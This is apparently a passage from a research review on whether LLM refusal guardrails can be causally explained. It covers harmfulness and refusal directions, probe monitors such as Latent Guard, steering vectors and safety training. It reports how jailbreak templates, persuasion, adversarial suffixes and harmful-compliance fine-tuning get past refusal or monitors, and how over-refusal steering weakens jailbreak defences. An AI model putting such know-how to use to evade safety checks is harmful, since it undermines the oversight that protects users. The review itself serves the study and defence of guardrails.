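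Chat software adds a few formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. When the researchers left these tokens out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggested that the model forms much of its refusal at the formatting tokens, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token.

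Harmfulness and refusal usually coincide, which makes them hard to tell apart. The researchers computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of two exceptional groups, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, these exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in later layers.

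These groupings are evidence of decodability. To test control, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position. They call the difference at the end of the request the harmfulness direction and the difference at the last formatting token the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and adding the refusal direction raised it to as much as 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

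A steering test on ordinary requests would therefore show that both directions induce refusal, at least in Llama 3. To tell them apart, the researchers appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". This sets E to 1 in the example above, because the user now wants a classification.

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts changed replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful prompts changed replies from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

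The harmfulness result is stronger evidence than steering in a single context, because the same kind of edit causes refusals when the user makes a request and an affirmative reply when the user asks for a classification. A variable like H would have both effects, but a direction that only produces words of refusal would not. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both a word of refusal and the correct classification of a harmless prompt. But subtracting that direction from harmless prompts tended to produce affirmative replies, so it seems to affect the wording of the reply more than the judgement.

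Still, these are steering experiments, not interchange interventions. The steered activations may be unnatural, and because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, the vector may also reflect differences in topic or style. An interchange test would swap the value along the harmfulness direction between individual prompts, using all four combinations of H and E, and compare each outcome with the algorithm's prediction.

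H may also be more than one variable. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. An algorithm with one variable for each category might describe these models better.

#### A monitor for harmfulness

If the two properties are separate, a jailbreak could stop a refusal without changing the harmfulness reading. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some prompts with adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to get an answer) or jailbreak templates. Requests rewritten to be persuasive sometimes lowered the harmfulness reading as well.

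They built a monitor, Latent Guard, that averages this reading over all layers at the last token of the request. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Each cell in the table gives Latent Guard's accuracy first, then that of Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. The first four columns cover harmful prompts that the model answered, and the last covers harmless prompts that it refused.

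| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates | Plain harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 / 100 | 41.6 / 0.0 | 100 / 76.0 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 100 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 78.5 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2 | 100 / 97.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard is clearly better on persuasion prompts, but it still misses between a quarter and 58% of them. On Qwen2 it misses nearly half of the jailbreak templates and nearly half of the plain harmful requests. Either the model's internal representation of harmfulness is often wrong in these cases, or the direction captures only part of that representation.

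The researchers also trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness reading barely changed. This fits the idea that the training affected only what happens downstream of H. However, Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation, which we would expect to change when the model stops refusing. The readings may therefore be stable because this training has little effect on activations at either position, not because it spares harmfulness in particular.

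### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates activations, but the definition of causal abstraction would allow any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Under five assumptions, some map aligns any given algorithm with any given network:

- The inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
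- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The key assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the base and the source from their activations, look up the algorithm's answer, and insert an activation that leads to it. The answer comes from the map, with the network performing only the last step. One could therefore align the algorithm for H and E with a model that reaches the same answers by matching keywords.

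Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names, using an algorithm whose single variable records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. On a different task, one algorithm stayed at around 50% IIA even with a non-linear map, which the researchers attribute to the map's limited capacity.

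One reply is to permit only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map improved roughly as the model did, and approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. This makes the linear result more informative, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The restriction may exclude little for now, because there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). However, linear maps can find only linear variables, so their success does not show that all variables are linear.

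The same disagreement arose over flexible probes. A network with random weights can serve as a control for an alignment map, just as Hewitt and Liang's random labels do for a probe.

Another reply is to require that the map generalise to new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on separate sets of names, its accuracy on the new names was low. The maps did well on the other test sets, which also contained new sentences, so an ordinary split between training and test data is too easy a test. For a guardrail, the test prompts should cover topics and phrasings that were absent from the map's training data.

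Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A direction in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping activations along the diagonal between the neuron and this direction lets the subject's gender change "is" to "are", although gender doesn't affect the verb when the model runs normally.

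This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the model regularly uses the direction that changes the output. The researchers found such parasite features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model.

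The guardrail example exposes some false variables of this type. A direction that connects an unused record of harm to the final decision would fail the test because it would cause a refusal when E = 1. But the test can miss a direction that acts before the final decision. In the two-entry example from the previous section, h₁ is an unused copy of r, h₂ is always 0, and the model refuses when s = r + 2h₂ is positive. If refusal also requires E = 0, swapping the reading along the diagonal reverses the sign of s whenever the base and source differ in harmfulness, and the check on E still works. The diagonal therefore scores 100% on all 16 pairs, although the component plays no part in ordinary refusals. Even with perfect IIA, it is still necessary to check whether the swap has activated a dormant pathway.

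### Evidence from a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for locating variables in language models. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports MIB's results alongside those of its own method, PSI.

One of the benchmark's tasks has the same structure as the guardrail example. A prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks for their colour, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. The proposed algorithm finds the right option's position, then gives the label there. Suppose the source is another question whose right answer is in fourth place, labelled D. Swapping in the source's position should change the answer from C to A, the fourth label in the base prompt. A direction that only writes the source's answer would give D and fail.

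The table shows IIA at the best layer for each method, in per cent. The science questions use the same algorithm as the coconut question but require factual knowledge. The carry is the 1 that passes to the next column when two digits add up to 10 or more.

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | Whole activation | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, simple questions | Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 77 | 93 | 92 |
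| Position, simple questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 68 | 91 | 91 |
| Position, science questions | Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 74 | 88 | 89 |
| Position, science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 72 | 84 | 92 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 35 | 35 | 46 |
| Carry in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 45 | 65 | 64 |

Swapping the whole activation reaches 100% in both models and on both kinds of question when the variable is the answer label. It does less well when the variable is the answer's position, probably because the swap also brings along the source's label and much else. The learned subspaces are more selective, which is good evidence that these models represent position separately from the label.

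The results for the carry are less clear. In Gemma, DAS does no better than swapping the whole activation, and neither scores far above a random subspace. The low IIA could mean that the model adds numbers without computing a carry, or that it represents the carry in a way these methods cannot find. Muratore and Mathis note that different versions of the benchmark paper report different scores for this task.

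#### Using the model's own answers

DAS needs a runnable algorithm to compute the expected answer to every swap. PSI replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. In the coconut question, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's distribution over positions. If the model gives label C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, the target is 0.82 for second place and 0.06 for each other place. PSI then learns a linear subspace much as DAS does.

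With the same data and amount of training, the two methods performed equally well on the simple questions. PSI has the advantage of not needing correct answers. Muratore and Mathis trained it on 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma answers 79.7% correctly, and tested it on 589 new pairs. After a swap, the model repeated its answer to the source question in 94.8% of cases. In the 111 pairs where that answer was wrong, it did so 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

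Explaining a guardrail's refusal requires the value the model computed for harmfulness, whereas human labels record whether the text is actually harmful. The two differ exactly when the model makes a mistake, which is when a developer most wants an explanation.

Muratore and Mathis got a more mixed result when they applied the subspaces trained on questions with letter labels to questions with digit labels. Swapping from digit to letter questions had the predicted effect in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs, depending on the training method. Swapping from letter to digit questions worked in only 45.3% to 49.3%, although the model answers 95.0% of digit questions correctly. The subspace thus contains the position for both kinds of question, but with digits the model also relies on something else, which tests on letter questions alone would not have shown.

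The study also shows that control can work moderately well where interchange fails, as Geiger and colleagues' argument allows. A small added module learned to write any requested answer into a subspace without a source prompt. On the simple questions, it succeeded in 94.8% of cases when trained together with the PSI subspace, 81.7% with a subspace from DAS, and 83.9% with the directions along which activations vary most. For the carry, the jointly trained module succeeded in 63.7% of cases, while swaps from real prompts within a subspace trained only for swaps succeeded in 50.8%, about the level of chance.

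None of these tasks involves refusal, but PSI has a type of rule that would suit the guardrail example. It transfers the source's value only if the variable matters for the base prompt, and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged. Here, H would matter only when E = 0. The value of H could not come from the source's own answer, because the model complies when it only has to classify harmful text, but it could come from the model's reply to the question that Zhao and colleagues appended. Without this rule and this way of getting H, a list containing only "refuse" and "comply" would lead the method back to a direction that writes the decision.

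## What a causally interpretable guardrail would have to show

Interchange tests can show whether a direction carries the model's own value for harmfulness. A developer who claims to know how a guardrail works and when it will fail needs more evidence, but the field has no agreed standard for how much. The five conditions below are one proposal, based on the experiments and objections described so far.

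1. The developer states an effect and the inputs to which it applies. "The vector makes the model refuse" is too vague to test. "At strength 2, the vector raises refusals of English requests for help with fraud from 40% to 90%" is specific enough to be wrong.
2. The developer changes the proposed internal state and compares the result with controls, such as random vectors of equal length and vectors from unrelated contrasts.
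3. The developer traces the effect from the changed state to the output, and shows that ordinary refusals take the same path when nobody intervenes.
4. The developer swaps the proposed variable between prompts and correctly predicts the answers, exceptions included. If the variable is harmfulness, swapping in a high value should cause a refusal, except when the user only wants a text classified.
5. The developer predicts the guardrail's side effects before deployment, and tests confirm the predictions.

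A guardrail can be useful without meeting all five conditions, because they measure how well people understand it, not how well it works. The conditions are also partly independent. For example, someone with long experience of similar vectors might predict side effects correctly without being able to trace a path.

### Matching claims to evidence

Researchers often report an effect without stating exactly what quantity they are measuring. Joshi and colleagues call this quantity the estimand and want researchers to state it in every paper, along with the rival explanations their evidence does not rule out. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. In the same way, the question about harm that Zhao and colleagues appended distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

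Steering is one of the main cases Joshi and colleagues consider. By itself, it shows only that a vector can be used to control the model's behavior. Before calling the vector a causal variable, they ask for evidence that it keeps working on other kinds of input, that its effect stays within a limited part of activation space, and ideally that interventions on it combine with the model's other computations as a high-level algorithm predicts.

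To find out how often papers claim more than their evidence supports, researchers annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They rated each claim twice on Pearl's scale, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording suggests. They excluded one claim that rested on conceptual analysis. In 99 of the remaining 185 (53.5%), a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. The gap was one level in 76 claims, typically a patching result presented as "the circuit", and two levels in 23, such as a probing result presented as something the model "encodes".

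Some of these phrases may be convention, since "the circuit" can simply mean the one the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%, so they give 47% to 54% as the robust result.

The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because language models annotated the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then reclassified all 186 claims from the same instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. For Opus 4.5 it was 41.9%, about 12 percentage points below its first result.

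The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the researchers' preset threshold of 0.6. It was only 0.11 for the annotators' confidence in their ratings. Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but because agreement on confidence was so low, this pattern may reflect only how one model rates its own confidence.

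The paper's definitions are also inconsistent. Its annotation rules put "encodes" on the highest level, but its checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. The rules classify interchange interventions as interventional evidence, but the checklist classifies them as counterfactual. Following the checklist on either point would remove some of the gaps. The rules also put "controls" on the highest level, although the paper uses the term "control handle" for what steering does establish.

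The study is good evidence that loose wording is common, but weak evidence of how common. Joshi and colleagues say it does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable. A reader cannot infer from words like "mediates" or "represents" which of the five conditions a guardrail's developer has met.

### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

The same paper's abstract makes a stronger claim about single cases, that counterfactual claims are "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. If that were true of language models, nobody could establish why a guardrail failed on a particular request.

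Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background factors from what happened, change the variable of interest, and run the system forward with the same background factors. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack the structural model that the other two require. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if one layer had held its activation for the Colosseum.

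This argument seems too strong when applied to a language model. The network is the structural model, and if the random seed was recorded, there are no background factors left to infer. Anyone with the weights can therefore insert the Colosseum activation and see what the model would have written.

Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this. In their refusal example, they accept that an intervention would have caused a refusal in one particular run, and they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Their objection is much stronger against questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the harm, because these questions do not specify which activation to insert.

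Suppose a model refuses when the score

s = 2H + D − 2.5

is positive. H is 1 if the earlier layers have detected an intention to hurt someone, and D is 1 if they have detected a dangerous substance. On a request that got past the guardrail, both were 0, so s was −2.5. If a developer sets H to 1 and leaves D at 0, s is −0.5 and the model still complies. But suppose that in ordinary requests the two always occur together. Setting both to 1 gives a score of 0.5, and the model refuses. Each rerun is exact, and they give opposite answers to the question about recognising harm. The developer has to decide whether "recognised the harm" means a change in H alone or in everything that normally accompanies it.

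A similar choice arises after the point of intervention, where later components can be left to respond or held fixed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads made up for most of the loss. Had they also frozen the backup heads at their original outputs, the loss would have been larger. The question of what would have happened without the Name Movers therefore has at least two correct answers. In a long response, a rerun can also either keep the words already written or let the model write new ones. If the model writes new ones and steering changes the first word from "Sure" to "Sorry", the rest of the response may change only because that word did.

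A counterfactual about activations can be checked once someone has specified what changes and what stays fixed. A counterfactual about harmfulness also requires evidence that the inserted activation values represent harmfulness, which the condition on swaps is meant to provide. Even a well-specified counterfactual concerns only one request, so a developer who wants to predict the next failure also needs to know whether the result holds for other requests.

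### Side effects that standard checks miss

Predicting side effects matters because a guardrail's tests usually cover the behaviour it was built to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a realistic prop knife to use in a play.

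One paper separates three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it preserves this related behaviour even when the inputs change, here by adding jailbreaks. The paper reviews 12 earlier papers on steering and finds none that tested robust specificity.

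They compared five steering methods on four models, using 256 training examples. The versions reported here all aimed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Four methods did this by including harmful requests paired with refusals in the training data. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal, removes from the first whatever it shares with the second, and projects the remainder out of the activations.

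Each cell in the table shows results for the unsteered model, the difference in means and partial orthogonalisation, in that order. The safety scores are based on ratings by Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, and higher is safer.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered, % | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 / 92 / 93 | 97 / 93 / 94 | 55 / 27 / 30 |
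| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 / 94 / 91 | 88 / 86 / 93 | 60 / 44 / 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 / 100 / 96 | 95 / 87 / 96 | 92 / 77 / 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 / 81 / 72 | 92 / 96 / 96 | 60 / 44 / 50 |

Steered models answered more harmless requests and mostly kept refusing plainly harmful ones. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics held up for most methods. But safety scores under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points. The largest drop was from 55 to 25, in Llama 3.1 8B steered with a vector from a linear probe.

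Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen's activations at layer 20, where harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. That would hide the problem from a standard check that tests only plain harmful requests. For example, suppose a model refuses when a score is above 0. Plain harmful requests score 5, while harmful requests with jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous both score 1. Steering subtracts 2 from every score. The harmless requests fall to −1, so the model answers them, as intended. Plain harmful requests fall to 3 and the model still refuses them, so the guardrail passes the check. But the requests with jailbreaks also fall to −1, and the model complies.

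In this example, the benefit and the side effect have the same cause. A test on plain harmful requests cannot detect the side effect because those requests start far from the refusal threshold. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a two-dimensional plot of activations in one model. A stronger test would be to measure how far each kind of request lies from the threshold and use those distances to predict which requests would cross it at a given strength.

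The pattern also appeared outside refusal. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on information in the prompt instead of what they had learned in training, the models became easier to mislead with irrelevant information.

### Does overlap with refusal explain the damage?

If side effects come from overlap between directions, a developer could calculate the overlap before deployment. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered towards traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, with and without simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

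They then compared each vector with a refusal direction computed by Arditi's method. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the vector pointed away from the refusal direction and less often when it pointed along it. For one of the attacks, the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effects on success rate in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen 2.5 3B. In the largest model, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine went with an additional rise in success rate of about 19 points per unit of steering strength.

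These correlations are strong but rest on few data points. The published figures for Qwen 3B imply about nine vectors. Li and colleagues also chose the attack with the clearest effect and fitted the line to all the vectors. A forecast would have to use the line to predict the effect of a vector left out of the fit.

One experiment tested causation by removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steering with the rest. If that part caused the damage, removing it should have largely eliminated the damage. Instead, the average size of the change in attack success, whether up or down, shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B under the same attack, it shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

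A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts the side effect much better than it explains it. A vector that opposes this direction may also oppose other directions that matter for refusal, in which case the cosine would be a marker for all of them. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they also suggest that later layers may rebuild the component the researchers removed. Both explanations are consistent with the many refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found and the shared circuit that Cheng and colleagues traced.

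Goyal and Daumé's results also support the conclusion that overlap with a single refusal direction probably explains some, but not most, of the lost robustness. Partial orthogonalisation removes the overlap with justified refusal by design, yet safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, which is 11% to 40% less than it fell with the difference in means. The comparison is rough because the two methods also edit activations in different ways.

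Other side effects are harder to anticipate. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that measures many behaviours, found that suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic, while the effect on explicit bias varied by model. Steering against bias barely reduced bias but changed how often two of the models hallucinated.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict the side effects of steering before it is run. According to its review of earlier work, researchers disagree over whether overlap with safety directions is a reliable guide. Some found that similarity between vectors is a poor predictor of the outcome of steering, and others found that making vectors perpendicular does not stop them from interfering with each other. The high correlations that Li and colleagues report may therefore not carry over to other methods and behaviours.

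### Three guardrails against the five conditions

Each condition calls for a different experiment depending on where the guardrail acts.

| Condition | Probe monitor | Refusal steering vector | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated effect | Share of requests flagged, for each kind of request | Change in refusals at a fixed strength | Change in refusals compared with the model before training |
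| Intervention with controls | Edit only the words that make a prompt harmful; as a control, edit other words | Add the vector; as controls, add random vectors and vectors from unrelated contrasts | Train on refusals; as a control, train equally long on harmless answers |
| Traced path | From the prompt to the score | From the steered layer to the answer, compared with ordinary refusals | From the prompt to the answer, before and after training |
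| Correct swaps | Swap harmfulness between prompts and predict the score | Swap the reading along the vector between prompts and predict the answer | Swap harmfulness between prompts and predict the answer |
| Predicted side effects | False alarms | Weaker defences, changes in other behaviours | Refusals of harmless requests, changes in other behaviours |

#### A probe monitor

The Gemini probes meet the condition on stated effects well. Kramár and colleagues reported error rates for each kind of request and stated plainly where the probes failed. Joshi and colleagues chose that paper as one of two good examples of wording that matches the evidence.

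A monitor's side effects are also the easiest to forecast, because it leaves the model's computation unchanged. A developer can run the probe on real traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything and count the false alarms.

The remaining conditions concern how the prompt leads to the score. Wu and Wei's pairs of nearly identical texts come close to a controlled intervention on the prompt. But the reported tests of production probes do not trace which computations turn a difference between prompts into a difference in score. Without that trace, a developer cannot predict which rewordings will get past the probe. Testing revealed that Google's selected probe missed many attacks rewritten as stories, a weakness that developers might have predicted from such a trace.

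#### A refusal steering vector

Steering research best meets the requirement for controlled interventions. For controls, Leung used random vectors, and Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness used vectors from unrelated contrasts. Cheng and colleagues traced the path of steering's effect after the steered layer but did not show that refusals without steering follow the same path.

There is less evidence about swapping values between individual prompts, because Zhao and colleagues tested their harmfulness direction by adding and subtracting it instead.

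Of these conditions, steering is furthest from meeting the one on side effects. Goyal and Daumé's vectors would have passed the usual checks. Measuring their cosine similarity with the refusal direction might have revealed a problem, but not how much damage would remain after the developer removed the overlap.

#### Safety training

Safety training is the hardest of the three to explain. A probe reads from known layers and a steering vector enters at a known one, but training can change weights throughout the network. Comparing the model before and after training is still an intervention, on the weights. If a control model receives the same amount of training on harmless answers, the comparison can show that the refusal examples caused the change in behaviour, but not which of the changed weights mattered.

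The trained model has the advantage that its refusals are the ordinary ones, which a steering study can only imitate, so a successful swap of harmfulness between prompts would be direct evidence about the guardrail itself. Attribution graphs can begin to trace the guardrail's path, although they cover one prompt at a time.

The side effects of safety training are known mostly because people measured them afterwards. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless requests in one set and 57% in a harder one. Both sets were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. The same model scored 97 for safety on plain harmful requests and 55 with jailbreaks. A good causal account of the training would have predicted both the mistaken refusals and the weakness to jailbreaks from the training examples.

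### The pragmatic objection

Meeting these conditions would take a lot of work, and some researchers doubt that it is the best use of their time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. They now work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that nobody can yet measure. They recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

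On this view, a guardrail only needs to perform well on good proxy tasks, whether or not anyone knows which variable it acts on. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. The Gemini probes also support this view, since they reached production without a causal account of what they detect.

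Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. A score does not show whether those explanations have been ruled out. Their example is a set of probes, built on sparse autoencoder features, that failed when the test data differed from the training data. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly endorses the pragmatic approach, adds that the more a team optimises a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal.

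Over-refusal steering illustrates the reply well. The steered models did well on the usual proxies, which were refusals of plain harmful requests and scores on general benchmarks, while their defences against jailbreaks weakened. But the case also supports the pragmatists, because Goyal and Daumé found the problem by using a better proxy task, which earlier studies had left out, and didn't need a causal variable to do so.

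The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to choose the next test. Developers cannot try every jailbreak, and attackers will look for the ones they missed. In the example with scores of 5 and 1, a developer who knows the mechanism would know to test requests near the threshold. Otherwise, someone would have to think of the right test or wait for an attack. Goyal and Daumé make the related point that simply tuning a steering vector on known jailbreaks may not work for new ones.

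Causal analysis has not yet been shown to give better warnings. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the worry about deployment, and they leave it to future work to show that their framework can predict failures. A fair trial would have two teams forecast which kinds of request will get past a new guardrail, one using only past test scores and the other using both those scores and causal evidence. If the second team's forecasts were no better, the pragmatists would be right that the extra conditions are not worth the effort.
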